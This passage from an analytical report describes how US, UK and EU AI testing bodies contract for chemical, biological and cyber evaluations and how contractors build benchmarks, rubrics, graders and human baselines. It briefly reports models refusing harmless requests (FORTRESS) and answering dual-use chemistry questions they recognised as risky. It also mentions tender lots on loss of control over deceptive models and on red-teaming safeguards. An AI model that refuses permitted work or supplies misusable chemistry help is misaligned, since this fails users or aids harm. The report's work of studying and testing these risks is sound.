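*2025 in Review*, by SecureBio's directors (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), mentions a "US CAISI Bio R&D contract", presumably this order. That description suggests the order covers research as well as the delivery of finished questions. Signature Science offers laboratory uplift studies and adversarial testing of models by specialists in chemical and biological threats. When it announced its selection in October 2025, it said CAISI would issue the orders in the future.

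No later order appears to be public, and NIST does not appear to have announced whether it exercised the first option year, which would have begun on 18 August 2026. The Federal Compass entry lists only the October 2025 order, but the entry is undated and may be out of date. NIST may have extended the agreements without announcing it, or it may have let them lapse during a summer in which officials restricted CAISI's publications and the White House became more involved in running CAISI.

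A contractor cannot prudently hire two virologists on the strength of an agreement that may never produce an order. It needs other income to keep its specialists between orders. A large firm such as Deloitte or Battelle can move people to other projects more easily than a small nonprofit can. NIST keeps its own risk low by making no commitment, but it may end up with fewer specialist suppliers to choose from.

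### Scale AI's research agreement

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that became public in October 2026, came from a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) between NIST and Scale AI that was announced in February 2025. Congress created CRADAs in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 so that government laboratories could do joint research with companies, universities and other outside partners.

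Under that law, the laboratory can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but it cannot give its partner money. The partner may contribute money, people and equipment. Each side usually covers its own costs. Because a CRADA is not a purchase, the agency does not have to hold a competition. The parties negotiate the research plan and the rights to the results, and work can begin as soon as the agreement takes effect, without a separate order.

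Both sides therefore promise to do research. A buyer can refuse to pay for a faulty benchmark, or at least demand corrections before it pays, but CAISI had no payment to withhold from Scale. It could withdraw its staff or decline to use the result. Those options gave it less leverage than a buyer has, though a company that hopes for government work has reason to care about its reputation with the agency.

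Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, told FedScoop that the company had been in contact with the AI Safety Institute since the institute's early days. He said Scale had the expertise and capacity to build evaluations for the partnership, while the government knew about a range of risks and could bring the relevant people together. Scale asked which areas of national security they should begin with, and the government chose chemistry. A research lead from Scale worked alongside the centre's staff.

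This is Scale's account of the division of labour, and CAISI's may differ. If it is accurate, the government chose the broad subject and Scale did most of the building. Scale also did some of the running, testing about 30 models on the benchmark. Fenkell left the analysis and policy decisions to the government. But chemistry is a wide subject, and someone still had to decide to test ambiguous questions, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, rather than openly harmful requests. That decision determines what a high score means, and FedScoop's report does not make clear which side made it.

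The first benchmark under the agreement came out about 20 months after the agreement was announced. The office changed its name twice in that time and lost a director after four days, so the legal form may not have caused the delay. Still, under a CRADA no payment depends on meeting a delivery date, so it is a poor choice when a testing body needs a particular test by a particular month. It is better suited to research whose outcome neither side can specify in advance.

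CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is closer to the usual purpose of a CRADA. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes open-source software for computing on data that its owners cannot share. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study ways to run an evaluation when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. They expect to produce methods that can inform voluntary standards, but have not promised a particular test.

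A benchmark that requires only its staff's time is attractive to a testing body with about $15 million a year. But this arrangement provides only benchmarks that someone else is willing to pay for. Scale has a clear reason to invest. Fenkell said the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other domains. A test of an obscure laboratory technique may matter more to national security, yet no company may be willing to build it for free.

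### The defence and intelligence request

On 11 March 2026, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness" to test vendors' AI products for government use, under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, 2026). A harness, the software that runs a model through a test, is broader than a benchmark. The Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for buying commercial technology, published the request, and companies had until 24 March to respond.

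The defence and intelligence agencies want to know whether a product is good enough to use, whereas NIST mainly wants to know what dangerous things a model could help someone do. In its March 2025 notice, NIST described experience of assessing AI systems for procurement as "not considered applicable". If a model failed most biology tasks, the result would reassure a biosecurity tester but disappoint an army medical service that had hoped to buy the model.

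The agencies want to test new models continuously against benchmarks for particular missions, and the harness must accept AI from any vendor, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). They also want to know whether people working with AI achieve better results than either people or AI alone. This requires measuring all three, whereas an uplift study usually compares only people with and without AI. Suppose that analysts working alone find 70 percent of the errors in a set of reports, the model alone finds 85 percent, and analysts using the model find 80 percent. An uplift study would record a gain of ten percentage points for the analysts. The defence comparison would also show that analysts using the model did worse than the model alone, perhaps because they overruled it when it was right.

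Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* that the agencies require vendors to supply a method for creating benchmarks at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. (DOW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The method begins with the capabilities a mission requires, breaks them down into measurable tasks, and places those tasks in realistic scenarios with clear scoring criteria. The benchmarks must be valid and reliable, distinguish between levels of performance, and resist gaming, in which a vendor tunes a product to score well without making it more useful.

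The agencies also asked for training materials and for methods that can adapt as models and requirements change, so they seem to want to be able to make benchmarks themselves after the contract ends. NIST came closest to this when it asked for infrastructure that generates tasks, but its notices otherwise mostly described tests that the contractor would build. Buying a method makes an agency less dependent on the supplier and reduces the number of outsiders who need to see top-secret test items. This works only if the agencies assign enough capable people to learn the method and keep using it.

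The baselines also differ. NIST's software engineering notice asked for data on human experts, whereas Jamison reports that the defence benchmarks should set fair baselines using open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models are cheaper to test than experts, and an agency can rerun them whenever it changes the benchmark. They also help the agency decide whether a vendor's product is worth its price, because it could run the open model instead. Only the comparison with human teams could show whether the product matches a trained analyst.

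The request also uses a purchasing method that NIST did not use for its ordering agreements, called a commercial solutions opening. The Defense Innovation Unit describes a problem, and companies propose solutions, beginning with a short pitch. The unit then negotiates with the companies it prefers. It usually pays for a prototype through an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from most federal procurement rules, and work starts once both sides have signed. If the prototype succeeds, the department can normally proceed to a production contract without another competition. Companies are not promised payment for responding to the opening.

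Doug Beck, then the unit's director, told the House Armed Services Committee that it had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion since its creation, and that 32 percent of the recipients were first-time vendors. The average award is about $4.5 million, 50 percent more than the ceiling for NIST's chemical and biological agreements. The awards cover every kind of military technology, so they are a poor guide to the price of an evaluation harness. Still, they suggest that a specialist evaluation company might earn more from the Defense Department than from CAISI.

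The two efforts could still support each other. CAISI's duties, according to NIST, include developing evaluation methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and a harness built to accept any vendor's model could probably also run tests written by NIST's contractors. Inspect, the British institute's free software, already does part of what the agencies asked for. A vendor might reasonably build on it and spend the government's money on the harder requirements, such as operating on classified networks and measuring people and models working together.

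## Agreements used in the United Kingdom and the European Union

UK AISI has mostly bought evaluations outright, through contracts that its parent department, DSIT, signs for it. AISI began in early 2024 with small purchases from single suppliers, and by mid-2025 it was holding competitions for contracts worth millions of pounds. The EU's AI Office started later and sought most of what it needed through one large tender.

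### Two direct awards in early 2024

In January 2024 DSIT bought two sets of services for the institute without competition, both from suppliers with American addresses. It agreed to pay FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that develops AI for biology, £235,084 for "tool-enabled bio evals" (DSIT, 2024). These were presumably tests in which a model can use software such as a gene database instead of relying on memory. The other supplier, the security company Pattern Labs, provided cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice between 1 February and 25 April.

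DSIT (2024) first valued the Pattern Labs contract at £195,434. In April, while the contract was running, the department raised the value by exactly 50 percent, to £293,151. Under the procurement regulations then in force, a buyer could in some circumstances add services worth up to 50 percent of the original contract value without a new competition, so this may have been the largest increase allowed.

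The regulations permitted a direct award when technical reasons ruled out competition, and DSIT used this justification to choose FutureHouse. The justification is plausible because few organisations had built biology tests for models with tools by January 2024. The department's notice lists price as the only award criterion, but this had little effect because there was no rival offer to compare the price with.

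In return, the institute got its evaluations quickly. Pattern Labs began work 17 days after the award, whereas NIST took eleven months to go from market research to its first chemical and biological order.

### The evaluation fund of October 2024

In the autumn of 2024 the institute set up a fund to pay for outside evaluations and "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025). The suite would have grown slowly if the institute had negotiated every addition separately. Smarter Society, a small London company, won a £2.3 million contract to administer the fund from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year.

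Under a direct contract, the department specifies the work, chooses the supplier and can withhold payment for a defective test. With a fund like this one, the department's only contract is with the administrator, which typically signs agreements with the test builders and pays them. The institute can still choose which proposals to fund, and this would be sensible because its staff know what the suite lacks.

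A fund makes it practical to buy many small evaluations. At the price of the FutureHouse contract, £2.3 million would pay for about ten evaluations, each with its own justification, terms and invoice. An administrator could instead pay 50 builders £40,000 each under one standard agreement and have £300,000 left for its own costs. The administrator could also reach individual researchers who would never register as government suppliers.

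The drawback is that the institute has less control over the builders. They answer to the administrator, which may lack the expertise to notice a faulty test. The institute therefore has to check the tests itself and make sure the administrator's agreements let it reject bad ones.

Spending through a fund is also harder for the public to trace. DSIT published the notice in October 2025, six months after the contract ended. It lists Smarter Society as the only supplier, names none of the builders, and does not separate the administrator's fee from the money for tests.

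UK AISI took a similar approach with the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for which it provides the secretariat. According to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), the institute needed an outside organisation that could "source, onboard, contract, employ and pay" the writers and other specialists. In both cases the government was paying for administration at least as much as for expertise.

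### The chemistry and biology lots

The institute kept closer control of its chemistry and biology tests. In late 2024 it held a competition divided into lots, which suppliers could bid for separately. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* describes the subject as dual-use chemistry and biology, or knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful applications. DSIT stated that all the institute's biological evaluation research would be based on peaceful applications.

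The work in the first lot included calibrating an automated grader, supporting human uplift studies, and "compliance evaluations". In British notices, "compliance" means a model's willingness to carry out harmful requests, while in the European documents discussed below it means a developer's obedience to the law.

To calibrate a grading model, testers compare its marks with those of experts. Suppose the two agree on 160 of 200 answers, and the model gives the higher mark in 30 of the 40 disagreements. The testers would tighten the rubric or the model's instructions and then repeat the comparison on new answers, because better agreement on the original 200 could mean only that they had fitted the rubric to those answers.

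The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, which shares a commercial team with DSIT, published *AISI ChemBio*, the award notice for the chemistry benchmark. The supplier was to write questions or tasks, draft the rubrics, and provide expert human baselines and expert grading. UK AISI would give "detailed guidance" on each deliverable. The institute thus kept the job of deciding what to measure and bought almost everything else needed to build the benchmark.

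Buying all of this from one supplier takes less coordination, but it can hide mistakes. If the chemist who wrote a flawed question also answers it for the baseline and marks the models' answers, nobody may notice the flaw. The buyer can reduce this risk by requiring the supplier to use different people for each task.

### The contract with Rethink Priorities

On 1 July 2025 DSIT concluded a much larger contract with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. The initial estimate was £2.5 million, and the total value is £5 million. The notice lists no options, so it is unclear what would release the other £2.5 million.

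DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized businesses. It used a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list of approved suppliers that companies can apply to join at any time. A department can invite suppliers on the list to compete without advertising the work again, which is why DSIT classified the award as "without prior publication of a call for competition" even though suppliers had competed for it. By comparison, NIST's cyber order that summer received two bids.

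DSIT gave quality 70 percent of the marks, price 20 percent and social value 10 percent. Social value covers wider benefits such as training or jobs for disadvantaged people. Central government departments normally have to give it at least 10 percent of the marks.

An invented example shows how much these weights favour quality. Bidder A scores 90 out of 100 for quality and charges £2.5 million. Bidder B scores 75 and charges £2 million, and the two tie on social value. A common formula gives the cheapest bid all 20 marks for price and reduces the others in proportion, so A gets 20 × 2/2.5, or 16. Leaving social value aside, A has 79 marks (63 for quality and 16 for price) and B has 72.5 (52.5 and 20). A wins although it charges a quarter more, and B would have to cut its price to below £1.2 million to win.

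These weights suit evaluations, because a cheap benchmark that measures the wrong thing is worth very little. They work only if the officials marking the bids can recognise good evaluation work from a written proposal.

The notice gives the contract's purpose as high-quality research and evaluations to support decisions about AI security risks, and does not specify a particular test. This lets the institute change the work as models change. The contract has an estimated value, unlike NIST's basic ordering agreements, so Rethink Priorities can hire specialists with more confidence.

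### Grants

On 3 July 2025, the day it published that award, DSIT (2025) also advertised the AISI Challenge Fund, which offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to experts anywhere in the world. UK AISI listed priority research areas but also invited proposals on other topics. The grants could support safeguards and other tools as well as evaluations.

A grant funds work that the applicant has proposed. The recipient normally has to do the research and report on it, but does not have to deliver a product to the funder's specification, and usually keeps the rights to the results. The first £2.5 million of the Rethink Priorities contract would cover between 12 and 50 grants of this size. That many grants would probably produce more new ideas than a single contract, but the institute could not rely on any of them to deliver a particular cyber test by a particular month.

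The 2024 evaluation fund shared some features with both. Like a grant programme, it could draw on many outside researchers, but it was meant to obtain tests for the institute's own suite.

### Smaller British purchases since October 2025

UK AISI has continued to buy small pieces of work. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) awarded £63,542.92 to SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit, to review the institute's methods of assessing risk. The institute depends on these methods to interpret results. This was another direct award, and DSIT gave the same technical justification as it had for FutureHouse.

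A six-month contract worth £348,959 began on 5 January 2026. It concerns the risks of integrating advanced AI into critical national infrastructure, according to the notice from the AI Security Institute (2026). A benchmark alone could not measure these risks, because they depend on how operators use a model as well as on what the model can do.

In the same month, DSIT announced a centre of excellence, with its own research programme, that would speed up the creation of new testing and evaluation tools (*Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The centre could eventually give the institute more suppliers to choose from, but it is a project of the wider department, not an AISI contract.

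### The AI Office's tender

The AI Office issued a single tender for "technical assistance" with AI safety in 2025. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice bases the request on three articles of the Act. Article 89 allows the office to monitor developers' compliance, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate their models. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

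When the office announced the tender in the spring of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported its value as €9,080,000. The breakdown below comes from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by an adviser on European procurement, and adds up to the same total.

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.80 million |
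| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.00 million |
| 3 | Loss of control, for example over deceptive or highly autonomous models | €1.80 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.20 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.20 million |
| 6 | Software for testing models as agents | €1.08 million |

These figures may be slightly out of date. The formal call for bids followed in July. A copy in a Romanian procurement database, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives an estimated value of €9,330,000 but does not explain the extra €250,000. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the Union's fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

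Both totals are modest for six subjects over about three years. At mid-2025 exchange rates, the British contract with Rethink Priorities could reach about €5.8 million, more than half the value of the whole European tender.

The first five lots ask for similar services, although the scope varies:

- workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds;
- new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission;
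- the adaptation of existing public tests to the risk model;
- a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments;
- complex evaluations on demand, such as uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts attack a model's safeguards;
- regular briefings on new models, incidents, elicitation techniques and safeguards.

Lot 6 provides software, cloud support and a method for running different kinds of benchmark, especially those in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, for instance in a web browser. The AI Office depends more on a supplier for this than UK AISI does, because UK AISI has its own evaluation software, Inspect.

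The private tools can supply held-out items but take longer to prepare than public tests. The Commission has also supported open research through Horizon Europe, its main research programme. Ideal-ist reproduces a grant call for new ways of evaluating general-purpose models. The results would help the AI Office enforce the Act and help developers assess themselves, which they could not do with the private tools.

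### How a risk model leads to a threshold

A risk model breaks a dangerous scenario into steps and estimates how likely each step is to succeed. In a hypothetical example, an untrained person has to complete three stages of a procedure. She has a 50 percent chance of completing the first, a 20 percent chance of then finding and correcting a fault, and a 50 percent chance of finishing after that. Her overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 percent. If an AI model's advice raises her chance of finding and correcting the fault to 60 percent, her overall chance triples to 15 percent.

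The workshop then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If it set the limit at an overall chance of 10 percent, the threshold would be a model that raises the chance at the fault-finding stage to 40 percent. Someone must still work out which benchmark score corresponds to that much help, perhaps by grounding the benchmark in uplift studies, as NIST had proposed.

Contractors therefore have some influence on how the AI Office interprets results. Officials decide whether a finding requires action, but a contractor will have helped to set the threshold before any model is tested. Contractors also help the AI Office work out what to build, whereas in the British chemistry contract the institute gave the supplier guidance on this.

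### The winning consortia

In early February 2026 three organisations announced that the AI Office had selected them. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the consortium for Lot 1, led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and red-teaming. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, for biological threats, and SaferAI, for governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering.

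FAR.AI expects to supply both benchmarks and assessments of advanced models, so the office is buying help with running tests as well as building them. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on Lot 4, where it will red-team for harmful manipulation.

If Lot 1 kept its original value, its six organisations share about €600,000 a year. NIST's ceiling would allow its five chemical and biological contractors a similar yearly average, but the European consortium has a three-year programme of work.

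SecureBio (2026) says that, for its part of the work, it will bring existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write new ones where current tests leave gaps. It will also handle quality assurance and human baselines, and build software so that the office can test successive models consistently. The existing tests should be useful to the office soonest, because SecureBio mainly has to adapt them to the risk model.

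SecureBio also holds one of NIST's ordering agreements, and SaferAI had won its contract to review UK AISI's methods four months earlier. Testing bodies on both sides of the Atlantic use some of the same specialists. This may make their tests easier to compare, but an error in a specialist's method could affect several governments at once.

Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) announces the work on Lot 5, which covers sociotechnical risks. Technopolis, a policy consultancy, had already helped the AI Office prepare its first code of practice for general-purpose models. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. They will design risk models, evaluations, and what Technopolis calls a technical compliance toolkit.

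The procurement adviser wrote the forum post because, in his experience, European AI tenders kept going to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but not the subject. Lot 1 is a clear exception, but Lot 5 went to an established consultancy that had technical partners. The adviser recommended that organisations with fewer than 15 people bid with a partner, and thought every bidder needed at least one significant earlier project to cite. Joining a consortium can help a small group of specialists make up for both its size and its lack of earlier projects.

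### The timetable and the start of enforcement

Bids were due on 25 August 2025. Technopolis held its inception meeting with the office in January 2026, and its project runs to the end of 2028. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Technopolis therefore had about seven months, a fifth of the project's length, before the office could use the project's findings in enforcement.

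Seven months is enough for holding workshops and briefings and adapting some public tests. It is a short time to agree on a risk model, write private benchmarks from it, measure experts on the same items and set defensible thresholds, especially since each step depends on the one before. The office could use the on-demand services sooner, because a red team can attack a model before the benchmarks are finished.

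The call for bids came almost a year after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, although the Act's main dates were already fixed by then. An earlier tender would have helped, but the AI Office was new, and the code of practice, which spells out how developers can comply, was still in draft in the spring of 2025. If the office had bought tests before the code was settled, it might have had to pay for some of them again.

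The office also has few people to supervise the contractors. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that more than 40 of the office's roughly 140 staff worked in its AI safety unit. The two counts may refer to different dates. By either count, the same small group has to review work on six lots while preparing its own investigations.

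Lots 1 to 4 of the tender cover CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Commission emphasised these risks when enforcement began, listing them at the end of July 2026 among the systemic risks under the new rules (Fortune, 2026).

The office began enforcement on 24 August 2026 by sending its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials can send such requests without a benchmark, so the office could use its new powers even if the contractors' tools were not ready.

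Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the contractors have delivered since January, because the new tests are private to the Commission and the workshops and briefings are for its officials. So a consortium that is on schedule may have nothing to show the public.

In July 2026 the office discussed a scoring system for evaluators whom developers hire to test their own models with experts from 19 organisations. In October it published a report on the workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The proposal, which does not cover the office's own contractors, would require evaluators to have expertise in the relevant risk and in testing, and to be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

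## How a contractor builds a benchmark and the skills it takes

Building a benchmark takes expertise in both the dangerous subject and measurement, and few people have both. DualChem, which Scale AI built under its research agreement with the American testing body, is a recent example of combining the two. It has 600 chemistry questions that either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm might ask. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports that Scale ran more than 30 models on them. The models averaged about 50 percent, and the best reached about 67 percent. They often recognised that a question was potentially dual-use, but in most cases answered it anyway.

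### From a risk model to a capability

The builder starts from a risk model and looks for steps where an AI model's help could matter. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends specifying the outcome, the actor and what that actor can already do. The builder should then identify the bottleneck that the AI model removes and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. These details determine which questions are worth writing. For example, questions about basic laboratory technique may be the most important in the set if the actor is untrained, but they are pointless if the actor is a trained chemist who needs no help with them.

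Two consultancies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, broke the threat down in unusual detail for a benchmark on bacterial weapons. Both now work for testing bodies, Nemesys as a subcontractor on the EU tender and Frontier Design Group under one of NIST's ordering agreements. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy that divides categories of the threat into elements, elements into tasks, and tasks into queries. The builders used it to develop 1,010 prompts. Because each prompt has a place in the hierarchy, testers can see at which stage a model helps most, and developers can see which safeguards to improve first. Some of the hierarchy has little to do with biology, since an attacker also faces practical problems that a microbiologist might not think of. Ackerman and colleagues argue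 that earlier benchmarks neglected these problems.

DualChem's questions cover laboratory chemistry, including molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. According to Sehwag, government experts informed the benchmark's scope and its taxonomy of questions. The government therefore influenced more than the choice of subject.

This step needs threat analysts, who study how past attackers worked and why they succeeded or failed, and scientists who know which procedures are hard in practice. The usual mistake is to measure whatever is easiest to ask about. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, criticises earlier ones for testing the recall of facts when the concern is whether a model gives help someone could act on.

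### Writing and reviewing the questions

Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote DualChem's questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them before Scale included them. Sehwag told FedScoop that a question might, for example, ask how to synthesise a protein, because the same process can produce a good material or a bad one.

This kind of ambiguity is hard to write. A question with an obviously harmful purpose only measures whether a model refuses such requests, which other benchmarks already cover, but if nobody could misuse the answer, the question measures ordinary chemistry. The writer has to know how working chemists phrase their questions and which of those questions would interest a poisoner.

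A question should also be hard for the right reason. *ChemInsight* (2026), a benchmark mainly about organic chemistry, requires its 203 main questions to challenge chemistry students at leading universities and to have answers that nobody can look up with a search engine or in professional databases such as SciFinder and Reaxys. It also has 50 simpler questions that each isolate one skill. Of these, 30 test whether the model recognises a molecule's structure and 20 test whether it can connect structure to properties. If a model fails a hard question about a reaction, the simpler ones help show whether it misread the molecule or reasoned badly about it.

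Contractors can also keep models from finding the answers by using unpublished results. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), from a company that is automating chemistry laboratories, argues that an ideal chemistry benchmark would include such data. Using unpublished data favours contractors with a working laboratory.

Reviewers look for wrong answers, missing information and correct alternatives that the writer overlooked. They need to know the subject about as well as the writer does, but in narrow fields most of the qualified people may already be writing questions. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark that mixes routine biology tasks with risky ones, 14 specialists wrote the tasks and the team reviewed them internally. Every routine task cites a published work in which it would have been relevant, which gives a reviewer or buyer something to check besides a colleague's opinion.

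Reviewers usually miss mistakes because they defer to the given answer or rush. People who see a question with its answer tend to find the answer reasonable. A reviewer who first solves the problem without the answer is more likely to notice a mistake, but this takes much longer. *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, a first-hand account of building another chemistry benchmark, describes a task so large that collecting and reviewing questions became a daily activity for an entire new research group.

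### Rubrics and graders

A short answer needs only an answer key, but an explanation needs a rubric. For an earlier Scale benchmark of models' safeguards, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, gave each of 1,010 prompts its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions. A rubric of this type for the vinegar question might ask:

- Does the answer say that the result will be too high?
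- Does it say that the leftover water dilutes the sodium hydroxide?
- Does it say that the student therefore adds a larger volume?
- Does it avoid blaming the indicator?

Two graders could easily give the same explanation six and seven marks out of ten, but they will seldom disagree about whether it mentions the larger volume.

Knight and colleagues also paired each prompt with a harmless version, to catch models that seem safe only because they refuse too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score, 14 out of 100, but scored 22 for refusing harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 for risk and 1 for excessive refusal. Testing with only the harmful prompts would have shown that Claude was cautious but missed that it also refused harmless requests from ordinary users.

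A rubric writer has to anticipate wrong answers as well as the right one. Subject experts are often bad at this because they do not think of the mistakes a beginner or a model would make, and they end up with rubrics that reward answers for sounding right.

The problem gets worse when a second model does the grading. According to *SciHazard*, automated graders lack expertise in specialised sciences and rely on superficial features of the wording. Suppose a model answers that the leftover water dilutes the vinegar, so the result is too high. The result is indeed too high, and dilution is the reason, but the answer names the wrong liquid. A grader without expertise in titration may well give it full marks.

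Builders therefore calibrate the automated grader against experts. *ChemExplain* (2026) provides an example on a large scale, although its raters judged the quality of questions and not of answers. Eight chemists, five of them faculty members, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated the same 600 questions on four criteria. The average agreement was 0.919 on a statistic called AC₂, which makes an allowance for agreement by chance:

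AC₂ = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₐ is the observed agreement, with partial credit for near misses, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If *p*ₐ were 0.95 and *p*ₑ were 0.40, AC₂ would be 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92. AC₂ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

The chemists and the model mostly agreed, but all 600 questions had already passed screening, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model can recognise bad ones. To calibrate a grader properly, a contractor should include plenty of wrong answers, especially plausible ones. This requires some statistical training as well as knowledge of the subject.

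Some builders avoid the problem by choosing tasks that an ordinary program can mark. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) preferred such tasks for *ABC-Bench*, a SecureBio benchmark of three biology tasks that models carry out with software tools. In one task, the model writes code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. A program then checks whether the code runs in a simulator, uses the right volumes and incubates the mixture correctly. To test whether the simulated results carried over to a laboratory, the team had one model control a real robot. The DNA assembled correctly in all three attempts, a better rate than in the simulator, probably because the model saw each error message and could correct its code.

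One version of *BioSecBench-Refusal* simplifies marking in another way, by requiring the model to accept or refuse each task and choose its reasons from a fixed list. But the instructions mention that the task may raise a biosecurity concern, so a good result could overstate how well the model would spot such concerns without the hint.

Ackerman and colleagues kept human graders because their prompts call for long, open answers. Fifteen experts in microbiology, biodefence and covert operations each rated 200 to 400 of a single model's 942 answers, so each answer received roughly three to six ratings. The experts scored accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and the likelihood that a user would accept the answer. At five minutes an answer, an expert would need 25 hours to rate 300 answers, and the testing body would have to pay for this work again with every new model.

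### Human baselines

To collect a baseline, a contractor has to find qualified people, persuade them to make an effort and prevent them from cheating, which now mainly means using AI. Liu and colleagues required participants to have a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Participants also needed a year of molecular biology lab work and two years of Python programming. The team checked their CVs, monitored them through screenshots from the freelance platform Upwork, and compared their submissions with model-written answers. Participants had up to five hours for a task and received $200 for finishing it.

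Participants averaged 33, 22 and 20 percent on the three tasks, and every model beat the median participant on all three. The comparison deserves some scepticism. Participants spent 175 hours on 34 scored submissions and two incomplete ones, or almost five hours each, so most of them must have reached the time limit. They earned about $41 an hour. Biologists who can also program often earn more than that, so the ones who accepted may not have been the most capable. And with only 9 to 13 people for each task, a few weak submissions could lower the average a good deal.

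SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test compares models with more specialised people. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Dozens of virologists supplied the questions, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Each question offers between 4 and 10 statements, and the test taker must identify all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the baseline, in which experts answered questions they had not seen before. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22 percent. The leading model of early 2025 outscored 94 percent of them, even on questions from their own subfields.

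Virologists can know virology well and still score 22 percent under the strict rule. An expert who judges each statement correctly 80 percent of the time will get all six right on only 26 percent of six-statement questions (0.8⁶), assuming the judgements are independent. But the rule makes guessing almost useless, because a random guess at six statements is right once in 64 attempts, compared with once in three on the multiple-choice version of the vinegar question.

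The participants in DualChem's human study had bachelor's degrees in chemistry. They scored about 32 percent without a model and about 48 percent with one, according to Sehwag. These scores are some evidence of how much a model helps a chemistry graduate, but much weaker evidence of how models compare with specialists or how much they would help someone with no training. A buyer should check that the baseline participants resemble the actor in its risk model.

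METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models can work on their own, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) benchmark has 189 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR collected 563 human attempts at them, totaling more than 1,500 hours. The people who attempt METR's timed tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

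Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed summarising a model's results as a 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the calculation fits a logistic curve to the model's results and finds where it crosses 50 percent. One way to write such a curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

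where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how quickly success declines on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. On HCAST and two other sets of tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If *b* were 1, o3 would complete 79 percent of half-hour tasks and 19 percent of eight-hour ones.

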